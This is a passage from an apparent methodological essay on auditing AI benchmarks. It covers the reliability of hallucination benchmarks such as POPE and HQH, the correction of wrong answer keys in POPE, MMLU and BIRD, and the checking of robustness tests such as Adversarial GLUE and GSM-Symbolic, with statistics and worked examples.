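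*Intervene-All-Paths* (2025) turns POPE into the same number of multiple-choice questions. This removes both the negation and the tendency to favour yes or no, although a model may then favour an option because of its position. Running several such forms and reporting each score separately would be more informative than averaging them, because a model that fails only one form has a specific problem that the average would hide.

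### Captions that change length

Captioning benchmarks avoid the problem of models favoring "yes" or "no", but their scores can depend on how the instruction is worded. The standard instruction for AMBER-g was "Describe the image." and the parallel one, which means the same thing, was "Provide a description of the image." InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B wrote 107 words on average for the first and 11 for the second. The share of objects in its captions that were not in the picture (the CHAIR measure) fell from 19.0% to 3.3%, and the model moved from worst to third best of 18 checkpoints.

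Longer captions tend to contain more hallucinations, because a model that has named the obvious objects goes on to less certain ones. CHAIR divides by the number of objects mentioned, which corrects for the amount of text but not for this shift to less certain objects. When caption length stayed about the same, the score did too. LLaVA-1.5-13B wrote 74 words and then 72, and its CHAIR rate was 6.7% and then 7.1%.

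*Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination* finds that averaging over several instructions, a common remedy, is inadequate because two sets of instructions that produce captions of very different lengths still give inconsistent results. An auditor should at least ask for the average caption length beside every hallucination rate. Without it, a model that writes ten words can look more truthful than one that writes a hundred, and the comparison doesn't help a user who needs a full description.

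### The benchmark that HQM's developers built

Yan and colleagues built HQH (High-Quality Hallucination benchmark) to avoid both problems. It uses open questions about particular details, such as "What are the horses doing?", which leave less room for habitual answers or rambling. The first version has 4,000 image-question pairs, 500 for each of the eight types of hallucination. The images and answers come from Visual Genome, a collection of densely annotated photographs, and the researchers reviewed every pair by hand. They removed questions such as "What is the man doing?" for a picture of two men, and an answer key that read "ASAP" where the sticker in the picture said "ASCAP".

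A GPT model labels each response as containing a hallucination or not, based on the question, the correct answer, a caption and the annotations. Yan and colleagues used yes-or-no labels because they thought GPT models were too inconsistent to grade the degree of hallucination. In the first version, GPT-4o hallucinated in 17.4% of its responses and BLIP2-OPT-3B, the weakest model, in 74.8%.

The revised version counts errors in the main answer separately from false claims in anything the model adds, and its overall rate is the share of responses with either. GPT-4o's overall rate is above 35%. The revised version also changed the judge from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the separate counts are useful. GLM-4V-9B, for example, gives good main answers but adds false claims to them.

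HQH scores highest on parallel-forms reliability and has the best reliability overall. However, its makers graded it with their own framework, and two features of that framework favour it.

One is the number of items. MMHal has 96 questions, so a few inconsistent marks can move a model's score. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test with k times as many similar items:

predicted reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

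Extending MMHal from 96 items to 4,000 makes k about 41.7. Its retest coefficient would rise from 0.8784 to 0.997 and its parallel-forms coefficient from 0.8412 to 0.995, close to HQH's 0.9962 and 0.9943. HQH's size could therefore explain its whole advantage in reliability over MMHal, without any contribution from the yes-or-no judgement. This isn't proof, because the formula assumes that the new items resemble the old ones and that their errors are independent.

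The other is the criterion. Yan and colleagues asked their human evaluators whether each response contained any hallucination, and HQH's judge answers the same question in almost the same words. MMHal and GAVIE grade how bad the hallucination is. Even accurate severity grades can correlate imperfectly with a count of responses that contain at least one error. Some of the gap between 0.9347 and 0.4545 is probably real, given how erratic GPT-3.5's grades were, but the comparison can't show how much. Yan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for all the judge-based tests to save money, and a better judge might have raised MMHal's correlation.

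### What the coefficients leave out

A correlation is unaffected by any change that shifts all models' scores equally. Average accuracy on POPE fell from 74.0% to 54.4% with the negated questions. If every model had lost exactly those 19.6 points, the parallel-forms coefficient would have been 1, even though the standard score would have badly misled readers about how the models handle negated questions. Reports should therefore give the average change alongside the coefficient. The change matters most when the claim concerns a level ("this model hallucinates in fewer than 5% of answers"). For a claim about a ranking, the correlation may be enough.

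Nineteen checkpoints are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If they were independent, the 95% interval around 0.3563 would run from about −0.1 to 0.7, which includes both no relation and a fairly strong one. The coefficients for POPE (0.3563) and AMBER-d (0.3636) are indistinguishable, as are most neighbouring coefficients in that column. But the checkpoints aren't independent, since four are versions of InstructBLIP and two MiniGPT-v2 entries differ only in whether the prompt includes a marker for the type of task.

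*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) handles the same problem in a panel of 79 models, most of them from four providers, by repeating its analysis with each provider left out in turn. Doing the same with the nine families here gives POPE coefficients from 0.29 (without BLIP2) to 0.47 (without MiniGPT-v2). So no single family is responsible for the low value, but the value varies too much for its second decimal place to be meaningful.

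Criterion validity is easy to misread. By a standard result in psychometrics, measurement error limits how strongly a test can correlate with anything else:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion).

If POPE's reliability is 0.3563, its criterion validity should be at most about 0.60, even with a flawless criterion. The reported value is 0.9634. The limit doesn't apply because the human evaluators marked the models' responses to the same questions in the same wording. If a model answers "no" to everything, the program and the people both record that it missed a chair that was in the image. The coefficient therefore measures whether the scorer agrees with people about given responses. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't show how the models behave when someone words the question differently or asks for something else.

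A more demanding check would compare scores with something measured outside the test. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) does this for tests of sexism, racism and morality, comparing models' scores with their behaviour in real-world tasks. For POPE, the natural equivalent would be to compare scores with how often models invent objects in descriptions that users request.

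The human marks also need checking. Three evaluators reviewed all models' responses to 100 items per benchmark, up to 2,000 responses, in about three hours per benchmark. Even if they divided the work, they had about 16 seconds per response when there were 2,000. That is plenty of time to check a "yes", but rather little to check a hundred-word caption against a photograph.

Nearly all the models in the study are early ones that few people would choose now, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. Newer models may well handle negated questions, and POPE's coefficient would then rise without any change to POPE, because a reliability coefficient depends on the test-takers as well as the test. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such work, also reports mixed findings on reliability that depend on the format, the prompt and the model. The study is still good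 evidence about design, because any benchmark that compares captions without controlling their length, or uses only one form of question, is open to the same errors.

Applications of HQM by other researchers are hard to find, but similar checks exist. *MEQA* (2025), a framework for rating question-and-answer benchmarks, also includes test-retest reliability, but defines it as how consistently a metric scores the same outputs at different times. This measures only the scorer's noise, while HQM's version also includes noise from the model being tested. When a language model judges the answers, running both checks shows how much of the instability comes from the judge and how much from the tested model.

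MEQA also rates internal consistency, which is how well the parts of a test agree with one another. Yan and colleagues leave it for future work. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) reports a Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, of 0.94 for a set of visual tests across 39 models and one student. For a hallucination benchmark with eight types of error, a low alpha would be a reason to publish eight scores instead of one.

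### Sound items and missing ones

POPE's content validity of 0.84 means the reviewers judged 16% of the sampled items unsound. If they sampled 100 items, as they did for the responses, the true share of sound items could plausibly be between 76% and 90%.

Content validity usually has a broader meaning. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for how well a test covers the different parts of an ability, and gives the example of a poetry benchmark that may never ask for a haiku. POPE would do poorly by that standard even if all its items were flawless, because it covers only one of eight types of hallucination. The count of types in the first version of HQM is closer to this meaning than the share of sound items is, but an auditor needs both.

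We also can't tell from the 0.84 which items are faulty or whether the faults favour particular models. If they affected all models equally, they would lower every score but hardly change the ranking. But the top three models on POPE are 0.2 points apart, or six questions in a set of 3,000, so even a slight bias among several hundred faulty items could decide their order.

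## Checking the answer key

An auditor can find out which of a benchmark's answers are wrong, and which models score higher because of the errors, by having people answer a sample of the questions again and comparing their answers with the key.

### Re-annotating a sample

The audit takes five steps:

1. Draw items at random within each label, such as "yes" and "no", so that there are enough of both.
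2. Have at least two people answer every item separately, without seeing the official answer or any model's response.
3. Let them choose "ambiguous" when someone could reasonably defend more than one answer.
4. Have a person with the relevant expertise settle every item on which the annotators disagree with each other or with the key.
5. Calculate an error rate for each label, weight it by that label's share of the whole benchmark, and give an interval.

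Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items. An auditor draws 100 of each and finds ten wrong "yes" labels and two wrong "no" labels. That makes 12 errors in 200 items, or 6%. If p is this rate, n the sample size and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval, which copes well with small proportions, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The confidence interval for the overall error rate runs from 3.5% to 10.2%, so a benchmark of 3,000 items could have from about 100 to 300 wrong answers in its key. The intervals for the separate labels are wider, at 5.5% to 17.4% for "yes" and 0.6% to 7.0% for "no". Narrowing the overall margin to two percentage points either way would take a sample of about 540 items. The overall rate also depends on the mix of labels in the benchmark. If nine tenths of its items were "no" items, error rates of 10% for "yes" and 2% for "no" would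 give an overall rate of 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.8%.

Errors in the key can distort scores most on items with a rare label, but a plain random sample contains few of those items. For example, a test of hallucination detectors might have 1,000 responses, 100 of which contain a hallucination, and a key that mislabels 5% of the hallucinated responses and 5% of the clean ones. The key would then mark 140 responses as hallucinated, although 45 of them are clean. A perfect detector would be credited with finding only 95 of the 140, or 68%, but would still score 99% on the responses marked clean. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) reports the same pattern in simulated diagnostic tests for a disease that 10% of patients have.

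Error rates can also differ between kinds of question. In VQA v2, a large set of questions about pictures, ten people answered each question. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) treats an official answer as disputed if four or fewer of the ten gave it. For example, two of the ten people gave the official answer "dissecting worm". Official answers are disputed for 0.2% of yes-or-no questions, 20% of questions about numbers and 34% of the rest. The last two shares are much higher among questions that every model fails.

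Ambiguous items should be counted separately from wrong answers because they need a different fix. The auditor can correct a wrong answer, but has to reword or remove a question with two good answers. Stanford AI Lab separates both from grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" and rejects "$4.00", where the key is fine but the scorer needs fixing.

### Agreement and correctness

Benchmark makers often report how often their annotators agreed, but high agreement is easy to reach when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two people check 100 passages for factual errors. Both pass 82, both flag 2, and each flags 8 that the other passes. They agree on 84%. But each flags 10 passages, and two people who flagged 10% at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds that level:

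kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. The Brennan–Prediger kappa that Bean and colleagues used assumes that each answer is equally likely by chance, which gives 0.68 for the same two people. A reported kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which version it is.

The example is close to real data. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers look for errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time on whether a section contained an error, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle any number of annotators, was only 0.15. When three language models judged short English answers for *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026),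 raw agreement between pairs of judges was only a little higher, at 92.8% to 96.4%, but agreement beyond chance was much higher, with kappa between 0.773 and 0.897.

Two annotators can agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and still both be wrong, for example because they both overlook a chair behind a curtain or follow the same mistaken instruction. When they disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show who is wrong. For *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a person and a model judge labelled the same 30 parts of responses and disagreed on 12 (kappa 0.45). On a second look, five of the 12 were the person's errors, three were the judge's and four were borderline. If the person's labels had been treated as the truth, all 12 would have counted as the judge's errors.

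Auditors will often have to measure annotator agreement themselves. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination in generated text. Of these, 27 gave no agreement figure and only 22 described quality checks. Only two reported low agreement, and Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that some studies with poor agreement left the figure out.

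### Relabelling POPE

For *RePOPE*, Yannic Neuhaus and Matthias Hein re-annotated all 500 of POPE's photographs. Two people agreed on the label for each question, which could be "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

| Official answer | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", all versions | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| "No", random objects | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular objects | 2.6% | 4.4% |
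| "No", adversarial objects | 2.2% | 7.3% |

When "yes" and "no" labels get equal weight, 14.6% of the questions have wrong labels or are ambiguous, close to the 16% that Yan and colleagues' reviewers found in their sample. The wrong "yes" labels mostly involve lookalikes, such as a scooter that COCO's annotators marked as a motorcycle. The wrong "no" labels involve objects that are easy to miss, such as people behind glass. Whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear" is ambiguous, and COCO's annotators were inconsistent about it.

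Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, removed the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models. Every model had fewer true positives, mainly because fewer questions had the answer "yes" (about 1,180, down from 1,500). InternVL2.5-26B's true positives fell from 1,402 to about 1,168, but the share of present objects it detected rose from 93.5% to 99.0%.

On the version with random absent objects, the number of false positives nearly doubled for most models. For InternVL2.5-26B, it rose from 60 to 111. The correct answer to about 140 questions had changed from "yes" to "no", and the models had answered "yes" to many of them. On the adversarial version, the number of false positives fell slightly, probably because some objects counted as hallucinations were actually in the images but had been missed by COCO's annotators.

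The F1 ranking changed much more. The table gives F1 averaged over the three versions, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE | F1, original key | F1, corrected key |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 89.3% (7) | 89.8% (16) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) |
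| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) |

Models that often say "yes" did worse relative to others once the answer key was corrected. Under the original key, a model that called a scooter a motorcycle was credited with a true positive, and one that correctly said "no" was marked as missing an object. Wrong labels were much more common among the key's "yes" answers, so the key favoured models that often say "yes".

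The two F1 rankings of all 17 models have a Spearman's rank correlation of about 0.005, on a scale where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. But the correction also reduced the share of "yes" questions from 50% to 43%, and F1 depends on that share. If we instead rank the models by the average of the share of present objects they detect and the share of absent objects they reject, the correlation is about 0.46. So correcting the labels changed the ranking a great deal, but part of the change comes from the choice of F1. The best and worst models were also only 4.4 points apart on the original key.

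### What a single pass misses

People can answer most of POPE's questions by looking at a picture. Long answers are harder to check, because a small error is easy to miss among many correct statements. Cecil and Freedman therefore added a second pass. They had GPT-5 search the chatbots' answers for errors and assembled 834 suspect sections, mostly ones where the human annotators disagreed or only GPT-5 had found an error. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then reviewed these sections.

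The experts confirmed an error in about 84% of these 834 sections, and the fact-checkers in about 75%. No first-round annotator had flagged an error in 424 of them. The experts cleared only about 131 sections, so even if all of those were among the 424, the first round missed errors in at least 293. An answer key based on a single round of annotation would mark those sections as correct and count a detector's flags on them as false alarms.

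GPT-5 couldn't have replaced the human reviewers, because it missed about a quarter of the errors that the experts confirmed. In the second pass, two experts reviewing the same section disagreed 19% of the time, and pairs of fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time. These rates come from sections that someone already suspected, so they can't be generalized to the whole set of answers.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) also used models to find labels that might be wrong, in two sets of news summaries used to test hallucination detectors. QAGS-C has 235 summaries and SummEval has 1,600. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each summary, gave a reason and quoted any unsupported words. A summary became a candidate for review unless both models agreed with its official label. Two of the researchers reviewed all 41 candidates in QAGS-C and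 the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

When both models disagreed with the official label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 71% of cases on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT-5 Mini's rose from 86.0% to 90.2%.

Some of the official labels were probably wrong, but this procedure favours the models. The reviewers read the models' reasons before deciding, and a fluent reason can persuade people of something they wouldn't have concluded alone. If the reviewers couldn't agree, a vote among five labels decided, and two of those labels came from the models under test. Nobody rechecked items on which both models matched the official label, so every correction either helped both models or helped one at the other's expense, and their combined accuracy could not fall.

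Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators judged each section before reading anyone's comments, which is safer. An auditor can also check a random sample of undisputed items, which may reveal errors that the key and the models share.

### Finding suspects through agreement among models

MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, has more than 14,000 questions, and re-annotating all of them would be very expensive. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts review part of it and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed. Some errors are copying mistakes, such as when the source gives the answer as B but MMLU's key records C. The corrected set is called MMLU-Redux.

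Reviewers can use strong models to find questions whose answer keys may be wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of them, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a third option for the other.

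One question is what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall, but all 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right, because GDP counts domestic production. The purchase adds to consumption and subtracts the same amount from net exports.

When all 12 models disagree with a key on this test, that is therefore very good evidence that the key is wrong, but this check misses most of the errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 of the keys in the comparison, and the models unanimously disagreed with the original key in only 34 of those cases. An auditor who relied on unanimity would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

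The overlap between the two searches also gives a rough estimate of the total. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If one search finds a errors, the other finds b, and c errors appear in both, the estimated total is

a × b / c = 85 × 63 / 34 ≈ 158,

or 2.9% of the questions. This assumes that both searches covered the same questions and that finding an error in one search made it no likelier to turn up in the other. Obvious errors are easier to find both ways, which would make the estimate too low.

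Agreement among models is weaker evidence of an error in the key when the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on MMStar, a multiple-choice test about images. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers across questions. The models unanimously disagreed with the key on 134 of the 1,500 questions, which the researchers call only candidates for label errors.

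Difficulty also affects how far agreement among model answers can be trusted. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. By the official keys, 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong on MedQA and 79.0% on the much harder MedXpertQA. Some of those keys may be wrong, but it would be reckless to change a key to match the models on a test as hard as MedXpertQA. A model's confidence helps identify wrong labels, but not reliably. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) finds label errors in 6% to 21% of the items in existing datasets. Of the labels that models opposed with over 95% confidence, more than two thirds were human errors, but up to a third were not.

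If an auditor accepts models' answers without independent evidence, the key will increasingly reflect current models' errors, and a later model that answers correctly will be marked wrong. The choice of model also matters. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) used Llama-3.1-70B to rebuild a key that lists the acceptable answers to each question. The new lists matched the old ones for 61% of the English items but only 29% of the Chinese ones.

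A key can also become unfair if reviewers look for missing correct answers in only some models' responses. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test built on Dutch word puzzles, reports this problem after a manual check of a few models' wrong answers. There were too many distinct wrong answers (18,866) to review them all, so the paper checks every unreviewed answer that occurred at least six times and rescores all the models. Rare correct answers can still be marked wrong, but the same rule applies to every model.

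### When wrong labels change the ranking

Suppose the key to a yes-or-no test is wrong on a random share e of the items, regardless of how any model answers them. A model with true accuracy A then gets an expected score of

A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e = e + A(1 − 2e).

If a fraction e of the answers in the key are wrong at random, the expected measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 6% of the answers wrong, a ten-point gap becomes 8.8 points, and the expected order of the models stays the same. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) uses the same factor to argue that random label swaps can't have produced a gap it reports, but notes that errors related to the score could enlarge a gap.

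Such errors can also change which of two models scores higher. Correcting an item's answer changes the gap between their scores only if the models answered that item differently. The change is at most two items' worth, when one model loses a mark and the other gains one. If 6% of the answers are wrong, correcting them could move the gap by as much as 12 percentage points, or not at all if both models gave the same answers to those items.

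Besides POPE's F1 ranking, a clear example of a reshuffled ranking comes from text-to-SQL benchmarks, where a system translates a question into a database query. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found faults in 263 of 498 items in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and 76 of 121 in Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%). The faults include ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries. One question is about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the official query uses a column that also includes kindergarten.

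They then took 100 random items from BIRD's larger development set, corrected 48 of them and ran 16 systems on both versions. A system called CHESS went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. The former leader fell to seventh, and systems moved by up to nine places. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.32, though with only 16 systems the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7. The ranking on the original 100 items had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set, so an unusual sample is unlikely to explain the change.

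CHESS's score rose partly because it avoided mistakes the annotators had made. In 12 cases, correcting only the official query changed CHESS's mark from wrong to right. In five of these, the annotators had left out the keyword DISTINCT, so their query counted duplicates. SFT CodeS-15B, which fell from 56% to 52%, had also left out DISTINCT in two cases and had been marked right.

The new key is only part of the cause. The researchers also rewrote 19 of the questions and 17 of the accompanying background notes, so the test itself was partly different. Correcting only the official queries produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.59 with the fully corrected one.

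Correcting an answer key doesn't always change the ranking much. In *RePOPE*, the new labels reshuffled the 17 models' F1 scores but barely changed their rankings on recall (the share of present objects that a model detects) and precision (the share of its "yes" answers that are right). The rank correlation between the original and corrected keys is about 0.97 for recall and about 0.99 for precision. Under the original key, recall ranged from 77.3% to 95.9% and precision from 83.0% to 96.8%, and these scores were spread widely enough that the corrections reversed few pairs of models. F1 combines recall and precision, and models with higher recall tended to have lower precision, so their F1 scores were close together and small changes were enough to reorder them.

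The number of corrections matters too. Correcting nearly half of the BIRD sample reshuffled its ranking, whereas the researchers' changes to the database, which affected only six items, barely altered it (a correlation of 0.95). But POPE's F1 ranking changed drastically with far fewer wrong labels. In both reshuffled rankings, the errors rewarded a habit that only some systems had (omitting DISTINCT in BIRD, saying "yes" in POPE), and many of the systems had similar scores to begin with. An auditor can check for this by listing the items with wrong labels and comparing how many of those items models ranked next to each other gain or lose under the corrected key.

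## Checking how a robustness test makes its hard inputs

A correct answer key can become wrong when someone alters the questions. Suppose a photograph shows a sofa, and a tester changes "Is there a chair in the image?" to "Is there a seat in the image?" The key still has "no", but the right answer is now "yes", so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If this happens to a share v of the altered items, a model that answers every question correctly before and after the change still appears to drop by v. A tester who reports a five-point drop therefore needs to know that v is well below 5%.

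Test makers can create hard inputs by altering ordinary ones, by searching for changes that make a particular model fail, or by keeping only the inputs that chosen models already get wrong. These methods go wrong in different ways, so an auditor has to find out which the makers used.

### Altered text that misleads people too

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, made an early large-scale check of altered text. They took five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and ran programs that swap words, insert typing errors or rearrange sentences until a model changes its answer. Automatic filters removed some of the altered examples, and five people labelled each of the rest. An example stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of the five chose the original label.

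Annotators rejected roughly 50% to 70% of the altered examples they saw, some because they disagreed with one another and some because the majority chose a different label. The paper's summary overstates this by saying that around 90% of altered examples changed the meaning or misled people. That figure includes the 60% to 80% of examples that automatic filters had removed before anyone saw them, either because they fooled one model but not two others or because the program had changed too many words. A sentence that fools only one model can still have a correct label. Even the lower rejection rate means that a test built from the programs' output without a human check would have had wrong or doubtful labels for at least half its items.

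Scores on the finished benchmark are also low partly because of how its examples were selected. ELECTRA, one of the best language models of the time, scored 93.2 on GLUE and 41.7 on the adversarial version, but Wang and colleagues kept the automatic alterations only if they fooled all three models used to build the test. The drop therefore doesn't estimate how often an ordinary typing error would make ELECTRA fail. A score of 100 isn't a realistic ceiling either, because a single annotator matched the majority label on only 85% to 92% of the kept examples, depending on the task.

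### Checking a sample of paraphrases

Testers now often have a language model write the alterations. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a model to paraphrase 53,966 benchmark questions five times each, with instructions to preserve the meaning and avoid negations. Avoiding negations is sensible because POPE's negated questions were hard to interpret. The result is about 270,000 paraphrases, too many to read in full, so the check has to rely on a sample.

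*Brittlebench* (2026) used samples of this kind for four types of alteration on six benchmarks. For each combination of benchmark and alteration, experts checked 35 items and a model judged 100. The experts and the model agreed 94% of the time on whether the alteration preserved the meaning. Raw agreement can be high even when the model judges poorly, if almost every alteration preserves the meaning. On a five-point scale of paraphrase quality, the rank correlation between the model's scores and people's was only 0.447.

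Thirty-five items are also too few to rule out a small share of faulty ones. If a share v is faulty, the chance of drawing 35 sound items is (1 − v)³⁵, which is 5% when v is 8.2%. So finding no faults in 35 items is compatible with a spurious drop of up to eight points. To get that figure below one point, the auditor needs to check about 300 items and find no faults.

The kind of alteration may matter less than whether it is sound. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that details such as replacing spaces with tabs had only a minor effect on performance, and that different kinds of alteration acted largely as interchangeable noise. If that holds generally, a few well-checked rewordings are better than a long list of unchecked ones.

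### GSM-Symbolic and sampling noise

A new version of a question can be an unfair comparison even if its answer is correct. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of GSM8K's maths word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They reviewed ten versions per template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly, so the new answers are probably right.

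Most of the 25 models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested scored lower on the new versions. Phi-3.5-mini, for instance, fell from 88.0% on the 100 original questions to 82.1% on the 5,000 new ones, while GPT-4o barely changed (95.0% and 94.9%). The researchers hypothesized that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

Before interpreting such a drop, an auditor should compare it with the noise. If a model gets a share p₁ of n₁ original questions right and a share p₂ of n₂ new ones, the standard error of the difference is

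√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

For Phi-3.5-mini, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12/100 + 0.821 × 0.179/5,000), or 3.3 percentage points. The 5.9-point drop is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 originals, so generating more new versions would hardly reduce it.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, applied a similar test to all 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the new questions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. Pooling seven models from different families gave weak evidence of a general decline.

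Two of the four significant results may come from a copying error. The results table in *GSM-Symbolic* lists the same score on the new questions, 25.6%, and the same standard deviation for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7B, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. It also lists 74.6% for both versions of Llama-3-8B, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals. The base models' new scores look like copies of the tuned models' scores. If so, base Gemma's large drop and base Llama's improvement are not real.

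The formula above also ignores that the old and new questions share templates. Suppose a model always solves 80 of the 100 templates and solves each of the others 40% of the time. Its expected score is 88%, but chance affects only 20 questions, so the standard deviation of its score on the originals is 2.2 points instead of 3.2. A drop of 5.9 points would then be clearly significant. An auditor with item-level results should therefore subtract the average score on each template's new versions from the score on its original. If s is the standard deviation of these 100 differences, the standard error of the average drop is s/√100.

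Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analyzed the results with a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. Tested one at a time, eight of the 20 showed a significant change. If nothing had changed, 20 tests would produce about one false alarm, so some of the effects are probably real. Base Gemma-7B is not among the eight, which fits the suspected copying error.

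Mirzadeh and colleagues had run their own significance test and found that nearly all the models they plotted differed from their original scores. But the test treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact, although that score is the main source of uncertainty. In a later version of the paper, they defend their conclusion differently. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem should solve every version in which only the names differ, so inconsistent answers suggest a lack of understanding even if the average stays the same. This is a fair point, and changing only the names doesn't make the arithmetic harder. But a claim about consistency is different from a claim that average accuracy drops, and testing it requires measuring how often a model that solves an original problem also solves its variants. Their argument also sets the standard at perfection, although people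 sometimes make mistakes on easy arithmetic too.

### When the new questions are harder

Even a significant drop may only mean that the new questions are harder. One original problem has 62 toys in total, and the answer is 14 bouncy balls. In its template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so the template can't reproduce the original. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points, but the other 99 templates may differ.

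Długosz and colleagues found that numbers in the new questions were larger across the whole set. When they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. They also had models write a short program for a computer to run. For phi-2, the drop then disappeared, which suggests it could set up the problems but struggled with the arithmetic. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, they found no better explanation than patterns learnt in training. No single conclusion about whether "language models" can reason therefore fits even these eight models, all from 2024 or earlier and with at most 27 billion parameters.

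### Irrelevant details that may be relevant

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported much larger drops on GSM-NoOp, a set of problems with an added detail that shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, someone picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Some models subtracted the five. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on these questions, and Phi-3-mini fell from 85% on the originals to 18%. The drops are too big to be noise, so the test's validity depends on whether the added details were really irrelevant.

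*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 forum post, recreates the GSM-NoOp test because the original questions aren't public. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new details, meant to be irrelevant, for 945 questions, and GPT-5.5 then judged whether each was truly irrelevant. Only 117 passed. One approved detail was that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls. A rejected one gave last month's sale price, which a reader might take for the price to use. On the full set, accuracy drops were close to those in the original study, but on the 117 approved questions they were between zero and two points, and none was significant.

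One objection is that GPT-5.5 may call a detail ambiguous when language models tend to stumble over it, and removing those questions would make any model look robust. The kiwi example is also hard to excuse, because small kiwis still count as kiwis. However, a more lenient second auditor kept 36% of the questions, and the drops were still not significant. Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because one of the tested models was the same GPT-4o that had done badly in 2024. But the new details may just have been easier to ignore than the original ones. People who haven't seen any model's answers should judge the details, and publishing GSM-NoOp could settle much of the argument.

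### Why a fixed set of attacks gives an upper bound

A model's worst-case accuracy depends on every change the rules allow, but testers can try only some of them, so they can miss failures. If the changes they try are valid, the accuracy they measure is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

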